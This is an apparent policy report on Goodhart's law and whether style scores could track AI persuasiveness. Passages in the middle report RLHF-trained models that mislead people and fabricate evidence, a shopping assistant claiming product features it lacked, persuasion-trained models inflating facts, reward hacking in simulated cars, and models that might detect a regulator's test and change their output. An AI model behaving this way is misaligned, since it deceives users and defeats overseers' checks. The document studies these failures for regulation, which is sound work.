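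In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy directly, but this doesn't change the target. Maximizers such as "totally" were associated with success in the quiz experiment, perhaps because persuaders used them alongside better explanations. If so, adding "totally" to a weak explanation raises the score without making the explanation more persuasive, and deleting it from a strong one lowers the score without making the text safer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning.

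*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another person with different goals. In the classic story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Suppose a regulator exempts models from human testing if they make fewer than 3 claims per 100 words. A developer whose model makes 10 claims in 200 words could get under the limit by having it add 200 words of pleasantries, without removing any claims.

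### How much selection on a proxy achieves

A short calculation shows how large these effects can be even without any adversary. Suppose a marker and persuasiveness both follow bell curves, and rescale each so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If their correlation is r and the two are jointly normal, then

expected persuasiveness = r × marker

The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Someone who picks the text with the highest marker out of 100 therefore gains about 2.5 standard deviations on the marker, but only 2.5r in persuasiveness, where r is the correlation between the two. If we use the 2025 estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, r is the square root of 0.44, or about 0.66, and the gain in persuasiveness is about 1.7 standard deviations.

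A regulator has the opposite problem, because the people under the rule want a low marker and may want to keep the persuasiveness. Texts that are equally persuasive still differ in their markers, with a standard deviation of

√(1 − r²) = √0.56 ≈ 0.75

If a developer generates 100 equally persuasive texts and uses the one with the lowest marker score, that score will be about 0.75 × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations lower than expected. A text 2 standard deviations more persuasive than average would normally have a marker score about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The lowest score among 100 such texts would be about half a standard deviation *below* average, so an official would mistake an unusually persuasive text for a fairly harmless one.

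| Share of variation explained (r²) | Persuasiveness gained by picking the highest marker of 100 | Drop in marker available at no cost in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.44 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.89 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The last row uses the best fit anyone has reported for the number of claims, and it still leaves some room for evasion.

These figures are only illustrative. The 44% describes averages for whole conditions, and the link is probably much weaker for single texts, which would leave more room for the proxy to separate from the target. But real counts don't follow a bell curve and can't fall below zero. If texts average four claims with a standard deviation of three, a drop of 1.9 standard deviations is impossible because it would make the count negative. The result also depends on how freely the feature can vary. A model can easily write the same argument with or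 without "clearly", but it may be hard to write 100 equally good arguments with very different numbers of facts.

The developer also has to know which texts are equally persuasive. If it just picked the text with the lowest marker from 100 ordinary texts, it would lose about 1.7 standard deviations of persuasiveness, assuming the correlation held that far down. Evading the rule with little loss of persuasiveness therefore requires a better measure of persuasion than the regulator's. Large developers could build one, like the scoring model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose among replies.

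### Over-optimisation curves

AI developers have dealt with Goodhart's law for years, because they train chatbots on a proxy for human approval. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers collect some judgements and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

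The standard study of what happens when a model is optimised against a proxy is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Repeatedly asking people to judge answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

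They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself changes. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the chatbot's output from the original using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the original chatbot followed

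best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, it has fallen back to its starting value, while the proxy score has probably kept rising.

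Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data made the decline milder. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and their example is answer length, a stylistic feature. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The researchers had seen optimised chatbots write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

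These experiments used GPT-3 models and a reward model in place of human judges, so the curves leave out errors in people's own judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length, one known shortcut, did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so other shortcuts evidently remained.

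Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The developer could safely optimise more if K is smaller, but if ln M is smaller, further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although the labels again came from a large reward model.

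Collecting more data improves a proxy slowly, because the limit on the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only 41%. A regulator who improved a persuasion score by running more experiments on people might see similarly slow progress, though nobody has tested the formula on persuasion.

### When a good correlation guarantees nothing

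*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that people adopt proxies because they seem to work for ordinary behaviour. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true goal across the situations and actions produced by some "base policy", such as normal human driving. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

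In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars were meant to reduce everyone's commuting time but were optimised for a proxy, average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway, which let the traffic already on it move fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Total commuting time became about 25 times as bad as under the base policy. The correlation had been real, but ordinary drivers almost never park on a ramp, so the data didn't show that it could fail this way.

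Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both improvements in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how differently the optimised system behaves from the base policy. If r is 0.66 and χ² is 4, the square root is about 1.5, so the proxy has to improve by more than 1.5 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. The bound assumes that the new system does only things the base policy sometimes does. By penalising departures from the base policy during training, the researchers improved the true score in all five of their test environments.

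A regulator can't use this remedy directly, because the developer decides how far a new model departs from the old ones. The definition also excludes the failure a regulator would worry about most, in which a model passes the style rule but remains as persuasive as before. If the true goal is to make models less persuasive, the rule has achieved nothing, yet this doesn't count as reward hacking because the model has done no worse than the base policy.

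How badly selection goes wrong also depends on how often the proxy is far from the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors, such as those on a bell curve, become rare very quickly as they get larger, while heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. More optimisation can keep raising the true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. With heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score without doing any better on the true goal, even if its behaviour hardly changes.

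To see why, suppose persuasiveness and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1, but one text in 10,000 is a glitch that scores at least 10 however persuasive it is. Fewer than one in a trillion ordinary texts would score that high. Almost every text that scores above 10 is therefore a glitch, and glitches are on average no more persuasive than other texts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

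Style scores can easily produce such glitches. A one-word reply, "Absolutely", has 100 maximizers per 100 words, while the gap that seemed to help explain Claude's success in the quiz was 0.15. An official who searched a million messages for the highest maximizer density would mostly find very short replies.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors were too. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, so their reassuring result for light-tailed errors may not apply to real reward models.

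### Leaderboards that reward formatting

Chatbot arenas provide the clearest evidence that style can affect a ranking that developers compete on. Users of an arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the arena ranks models by their wins. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

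They estimated each model's strength and the weight of each stylistic feature together:

probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + sum of weight × difference in feature)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is called *style control*, and the larger arena LMArena introduced a version of it in 2024. The strengths that remain are an estimate of how the models would rank if their answers were formatted alike.

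With all the features in the calculation, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. For length the figure was 8%, and for variety of vocabulary 17%. Readability formulas added little. Controlling for formatting alone changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Raw rank | Rank after formatting control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
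| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

When Zilinskas and colleagues also controlled for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

A comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gave no evidence that correcting the ranking for style makes it track capability better. Across the 38 models that appeared in both the index and the rankings, the index correlated at 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the formatting-controlled one and 0.64 with the fully controlled one. These differences could be due to chance. Plausibly, style control brought no improvement because better models also organise their answers better, so it removes real quality along with bias. Only an experiment that varies the formatting of answers with identical content could separate the effect of bias from that of quality.

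Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations, raising the odds of winning by 3% when people voted after several exchanges, compared with 16% when they voted after one. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model. But users chose whether to continue, so other differences between the conversations could explain this.

Choosing the best-scoring version of a model can favour bold text even if the developer doesn't intend it, and nothing above shows that any developer did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, that is like winning 64% of votes against an equally good model. Some of the advantage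 is luck, and if voters like bold text, some of it probably comes from picking the version that uses more of it.

Other researchers try to prevent the problem instead of correcting for it afterwards. *SocialArena* (2026) collects votes on short role-played replies, and voters have to apply detailed criteria and justify each choice. The longer reply won only 51% of the time. *BiasReducer* (2026), which corrects reward models for length and formatting, includes a test made from arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer. The longer answer in each pair was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that has merely learned to score long answers higher will fail this test. An equivalent for persuasion would be a set of messages that score low on a marker but changed many minds.

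### Training on approval

Models trained on people's approval may produce answers that convince people without being right. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model. In the study, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training with a reward model based on arena votes raised the share of answers people approved by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. People accepted 70% of the model's wrong answers, up from 47%. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence and even invent it.

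This result is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes serious problems in the original experiment's code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward it for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

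The replication left out the part with human judges and covered only one of the three set-ups. Still, the original experiment can't show that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model will learn to sound right if its training has no way to check whether it is right.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the user can't check. An AI shopping assistant described products to customers who could see only the prices. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for customer satisfaction:

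| What the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted | Said the product had it, before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's internal probabilities suggested that it had mostly stopped basing its claims on the facts, rather than become confused about them. A language model classified the assistant's statements, and these figures don't show how many customers were misled.

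Training made the assistant's confident statements less reliable, which matters for a style score. If the three situations were equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of its statements that a product had the feature before training (87.5 out of 120.2), but only 39% afterwards (97.8 out of 250.2). The rest of the later statements were guesses or contradicted the information. Anyone who had learned from the earlier model to treat confident wording as a sign of knowledge would have trusted the later one far too much.

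Direct training on persuasion can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement rose, but so did misrepresentation. One post about a news article, for example, inflated the number of deaths. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not depend on how the model changed them. Guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also covered conduct could make models both better behaved and more persuasive.

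Optimising for persuasion doesn't always produce falsehood, however. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade another language model improved by giving more information and expressing better-calibrated confidence. Simulated audiences resemble people only loosely, so these experiments can't show which strategies would persuade human readers best. But they suggest that the strategy a model learns depends on details of its training. A marker fitted to models trained in one way could therefore miss the strategies of models trained in another way.

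### When a proxy survives pressure

A marker is harder to game if it causes the effect. Removing facts from a message probably makes it less persuasive, since the AI's effect dropped under throttling. A developer who lowers the claim count to pass a test may therefore also make the model less persuasive, as the regulator intended.

A marker that contributes to persuasion can still fail to track it if the model has other ways to persuade. In the third 2025 experiment, models made 21.8 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 12.4 when they could choose their own strategy. At 0.30 points per claim, persuasion should have fallen by 2.8 points, but it fell by only 0.9. Changing the prompt therefore cut the number of claims by 43% and left most of the persuasive effect in place, even though nobody was trying to beat the marker. The marker could track persuasion even less closely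 when someone disguises a text to beat it.

It also helps if removing the marker would hurt the developer's business. Making a chatbot state fewer facts would annoy the many users who want them, and that could cost the company more than an experiment on people. But this protects the marker only if the developer has to remove it from every conversation. A model that stated fewer facts only in conversations that looked like the regulator's test would pass without its ordinary users noticing any change.

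Finally, even a weak marker can keep working if no one gains by changing it. A laboratory that uses claim counts privately, to decide which of its models to test on people first, gives its engineers no reason to lower the count. They gain a reason if a low count lets a model skip the human test and launch a month earlier. The marker can then lose its value even if no one cheats, because engineers who build ten versions and launch whichever one is exempt are selecting for a low count.

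## Rules that already rely on text features or other stand-in measures

Lawmakers wrote style scores into law long before anyone considered doing so for AI. In many US states, an insurer can't sell certain policies unless the text reaches a minimum score on Flesch's Reading Ease formula. Lawmakers wanted customers to understand what they were buying, but the score measures only the length of words and sentences. The insurer also writes the text and calculates the score itself.

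### Minimum scores for insurance policies

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of US state insurance regulators, writes model laws for states to adopt. Brenda Cude, an NAIC consumer representative, summarises its 1978 model act for life and health insurance in *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025). The act requires a policy to score at least 40 on the Flesch reading-ease test, use type of at least ten points, include a table of contents and give no part of the text undue prominence. Flesch's own minimum score for plain English was 60.

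States set their own minimum scores. NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025) lists a minimum of 40 in Arizona and Arkansas, 45 in Connecticut and Florida, and 50 for car and most health policies in Colorado. Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such rule. Many other insurance laws require "plain language" without defining it. Cude cites a 2022 count of 212 laws, of which 57 relied on a score and another 42 either combined a score with other requirements or let insurers choose between the two.

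Under the West Virginia Code's *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, which date from 1981, for example, the insurer calculates the score and one of its officers signs a certificate that the policy passes. The state's insurance commissioner can ask for more information to check the certificate, and can also approve a policy that scores too low. The standards don't require anyone to show the policy to a customer. Under the Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2018), a policy that scores at least 45 and meets some conditions on layout and wording is legally "deemed readable".

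The counting rules leave insurers a lot of room. In West Virginia, any group of words that ends in a full stop, semicolon or colon counts as a sentence, even if it is only one word long. Take this exclusion:

"We do not cover loss caused by: flood; earthquake; mold; rust; or war."

It counts as six sentences averaging about two words each. With commas instead, and no colon, it would count as one sentence of 13 words and score 11 points lower.

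Insurers can also exclude medical terms, legally required wording and any word the policy defines from the count, as long as they list and certify these omissions. Suppose a passage with 100 words, 4 sentences and 170 syllables scores 37.6 and fails. If five of the words are "deductible", and the policy defines that term, the insurer can exclude them. The remaining 95 words have 150 syllables, so the score rises to 49.1, even though the customer still reads the same text.

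An insurer can benefit without being devious, because policies are full of lists and defined terms anyway. Cude cites a common exclusion clause, which rules out cover for a loss "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence". The clause scores 45, enough to pass in most of these states. Her plainer version scores 61, but it mentions only other causes that act at the same time or afterwards, so it seems to leave out causes that came first. A customer whose house had suffered an earlier, insured type of damage might read the two versions differently. The plainer version scores higher because its wording is simpler, and the formula doesn't measure the change in meaning.

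According to Insurance Journal (2019), a trade publication, the biggest problem with these laws is that they don't address the content of policies. They also don't address how policies are organized. Brendan Bridgeland, another consumer representative, examined a 91-page California homeowner's policy for the same collection as Cude. It defined "dwelling" on page 16 and replaced that definition on page 82, without a page reference. Even if both definitions used short words and sentences, a reader could miss the change.

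### Rewriting a text to improve its score

While states were passing these laws, the US Navy was using readability formulas to control the quality of its manuals. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) tested whether this made the manuals easier to understand. Duffy and U'Ren took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each: one with more familiar words, one with shorter sentences, and one with both. The writers followed normal advice on clear writing and did not try to trick the formula.

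Together, the changes lowered the average grade level from 11.5 to 5.5, which should have made texts for 16-year-olds suitable for 11-year-olds. Navy recruits then read one version and answered questions about it.

In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before they read. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but shorter sentences did not help. The recruits may have had enough time to work through the hard versions, so the second experiment gave 571 recruits much less time. The weakest readers did about five percentage points better with simpler words, and shorter sentences again made no significant difference. In the third experiment, 124 recruits filled in missing words, the method behind the Navy's own formula. Scores on the original and the fully simplified version differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

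Simplification made a practical difference only in the fourth experiment, where 244 recruits had to remember a passage without knowing what the questions would be. Simpler words improved the weaker readers' results by 13%, even though this change had improved the readability score least. Shorter sentences had improved the score much more but had no significant effect on the answers.

Duffy and U'Ren then checked whether the formula at least identified the harder passages among the eight. For each version, they correlated the passages' grade levels with the number of correct answers. A negative correlation means people did worse on passages with a higher grade level.

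| Version | Average grade level | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, fourth experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Simpler words | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Shorter sentences | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

With only eight passages, the correlations are rough, but the formula predicted difficulty fairly well in three of the four versions. Even so, lowering a passage's grade level did little to help its readers. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that conscientious writers tend to use short sentences and also to organise their material well and give examples. Short sentences in existing texts would then be a sign of good writing, but an editor who only shortens sentences doesn't improve the organisation or add examples.

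Simplification may matter more for an insurance policy, if it is harder to read than the recruits' test passages. Duffy and U'Ren accept that a formula can help with extremely difficult text, as long as the writer doesn't tailor the text to it. That condition is hard to enforce once a company needs a certain score to sell its product.

Later research on contracts is mixed. *Read But Not Understood?*, by Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, cites a 2016 experiment in which simplifying privacy notices according to best practice had no significant effect on comprehension. It also cites surveys in which people correctly changed their interpretation after an ambiguous term was redrafted more clearly. Editing can evidently help when it resolves confusion about meaning, which a syllable count can't detect.

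Schwarcz and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,500 American homeowners. Participants judged whether insurance would cover a loss, such as water damage. Some first read the relevant part of the most common template for homeowners' policies. Reading this text made people less accurate in three of seven scenarios, by 18 to 33 percentage points. It made them more accurate in another three, by 13 to 34 points, and made no significant difference in the last. People who had read the text were also more confident.

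The researchers' best guess is that people stopped reading, or stopped reading carefully, once they thought they had found the answer. In the scenarios where reading did harm, the policy first granted broad cover and then took some of it away. The experiment compared people who saw the text with people who didn't, so it can't show whether a better readability score would have helped. But it shows that widely used commercial language can leave people worse informed than if they had guessed.

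Researchers found these failures by giving the texts to readers. An official who only checked certificates would have had no reason to notice them. Some officials noticed anyway when they read the policies themselves. Elizabeth Sammis, then Maryland's acting insurance commissioner, said her own staff had trouble deciphering what homeowners' policies say about water damage, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies*.

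The laws nevertheless still set minimum scores. Cude proposed in 2024 that the NAIC tighten them to an eighth-grade level, although the 2025 draft of her study with Schwarcz warned that better scores often don't improve comprehension. A stricter minimum might still remove the worst policies, and testing every policy on customers would cost far more. Researchers writing in The Conversation suggest that regulators could use bad scores to find contracts that need a closer look, while watching for companies that game the scores. Under the present laws, regulators usually investigate no further once a policy has a good score.

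### Company reports written for machines

Unlike insurers, who know exactly which formula they have to satisfy, companies that publish financial reports have to guess how investors' software will score them. The evidence suggests that they still adapt their wording to it.

Companies listed on US stock markets must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Many investors use programs to download these reports and measure their tone, for instance by counting negative words, as a quick proxy for how the business is doing. A program that detects a gloomy tone may sell the company's shares, although no law penalizes such a tone.

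*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the regulator's download records to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. It counted any computer that downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day as a machine reader. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that expected more machine downloads wrote reports that were easier for software to process, for example by separating tables clearly from text. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in this machine readability.

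A change in tone is harder to interpret, because a company with good news will use fewer negative words. Cao and colleagues addressed this by using two word lists. One was a general dictionary from Harvard that investors had long used, which treats words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published the other in 2011. It lists words that are negative in a financial context, and it soon became a standard tool.

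After the new list was published in 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on its gloomy words relative to those on the old list. Companies with few machine readers did not show the same shift. Better business news can't easily explain this pattern, because it should have made words from both lists rarer.

Cao and colleagues found that companies responded similarly to BERT, a language model released in 2018 that scores a sentence in context instead of counting words. Companies could run BERT on their own drafts and adjust them until the tone improved, so a more sophisticated text measure is not necessarily safe from manipulation.

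The study doesn't show that the new wording fooled investors, and companies with many machine readers differ from others in ways the researchers may not have fully accounted for. But the adjustment was stronger among companies with more to gain from it, as one would expect if it were deliberate. The researchers could detect it because they had a second measure that companies had little reason to influence. A regulator who used only the popular word list would have seen the companies' tone improve.

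### Rules on how chatbots express themselves

Recent laws on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, mostly avoid scoring the style of a chatbot's output. Lawmakers do worry about human-like and emotionally manipulative expression, which a program could try to score.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. This definition depends on what the system can do, but most of the duties concern its design. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be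 minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These rules do not prevent a chatbot from regularly telling adult users that it missed them.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to disclose at intervals that a companion chatbot is not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. A developer can prove that a reminder appears on time far more easily than it can prove that a chatbot could never harm a child.

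China's rules come closest to regulating the *effect* on users. The December 2025 draft covered AI that thinks and communicates like a human and engages in "emotional interaction with humans". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy research organisation, noted that this could mean only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. Five government agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction" (law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar services are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

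Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce "emotional dependency or addiction", or use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These bans don't list forbidden words or set a limit on warmth. A sentence such as "I'm always here for you" could comfort one person and help make another dependent. To show a violation, an official would have to look at what happened to the user, or at least at how the service treated them over time.

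The rules also bar providers from building a service to replace real relationships or control users' psychology, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies this ban as a design requirement. But the requirements that are easiest to check depend on hours of use and user numbers. A user who shows signs of dependence must get a reminder for every two consecutive hours of use. A service must pass a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

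A provider could meet the two-hour rule without making anyone less dependent, since a lonely user can dismiss the reminder and continue. The provider also controls most of the records that would show whether dependence had fallen. The authorities can close a service in serious cases or when the provider refuses to correct a problem, but fines under these rules are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The rules have been in force for less than five months, which is too short to tell whether the ban on inducing dependency will affect much beyond the features that officials can count.

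### Counting the computation used in training

AI law already has a proxy for dangerous capability that doesn't depend on a model's writing at all. It is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. For most language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and "words" are really tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the 2025 persuasion experiments, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

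The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, such as Llama 3.1 405B, has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, including evaluating the model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which Llama 3.1 405B would not reach, and reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ operations for its reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

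Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, made the case for such thresholds in 2024. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can act before a dangerous model exists. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold spares small companies and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

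The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. Better data and training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations could be matched two years later with an eighth as many:

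10²⁵ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, showed that this was a practical problem. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold, but the model performed about as well as GPT-4o on many tests. Developers had strong commercial reasons to make training cheaper, so compute would have become a less reliable measure of capability even if no law had mentioned it.

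The compute threshold is an especially weak stand-in for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues made models considerably more persuasive through additional training and better prompts. The additional training used very little compute by the standards of these laws, and the prompts required no training. A model below the threshold could therefore be more persuasive than a larger model above it.

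Compute is still harder to manipulate than style. Editing a model's output doesn't reduce the compute used to train it, and a developer that trains with less compute normally has to accept a weaker model or find a real improvement in efficiency. The EU law also lets a developer above the compute threshold argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The Commission's powers help only if someone examines models that fall below it.

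### Cars that recognised the test

Emissions tests measure something much closer to their target than readability formulas or compute counts do. Regulators wanted less pollution on the road, and they measured the pollution from a car's exhaust. The weakness was that they measured it in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect this routine. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used information such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

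The laboratory tests accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, so more precise instruments or more repetitions of the test would have produced the same clean results. A style score would be vulnerable to the same trick if a model could distinguish a regulator's test from an ordinary conversation and change its wording for the test.

Researchers exposed the cars by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. It expected the results to show Europeans how clean diesels could be under strict American rules. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

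The team published its results in 2014, but a large discrepancy didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator repeated the tests and found that the update had not solved the problem. Regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models until the company explained the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The regulators might have waited much longer for an answer if they had not had the power to keep new cars off the market.

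Carmakers could also widen the gap without secret software. The same research organisation found that cars in Europe used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015. Much of the increase came from manufacturers using leeway in the test rules, for example in how they prepared the car. Official test results improved with each year's models, but much of that improvement did not occur on the road.

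The EU introduced a new laboratory test for cars in 2017 and added a test on public roads with portable instruments. At first, new models were allowed to emit on the road up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators accepted a less precise measurement, affected by traffic, weather and the driver, because a road test was harder for a car's software to detect.

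## What validation a regulatory proxy would need

Regulators learned that the laboratory emissions test had failed when researchers measured the same cars on ordinary roads. Similarly, anyone who wants to write a style score into a rule could first compare it with the results of experiments on people. Psychologists and medical statisticians have spent decades working out what such a comparison must include.

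### Agreement with the right measures

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures something that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks and lists several ways to assess it, two of which matter most for a style score. *Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* means that it agrees less well with tests of something else.

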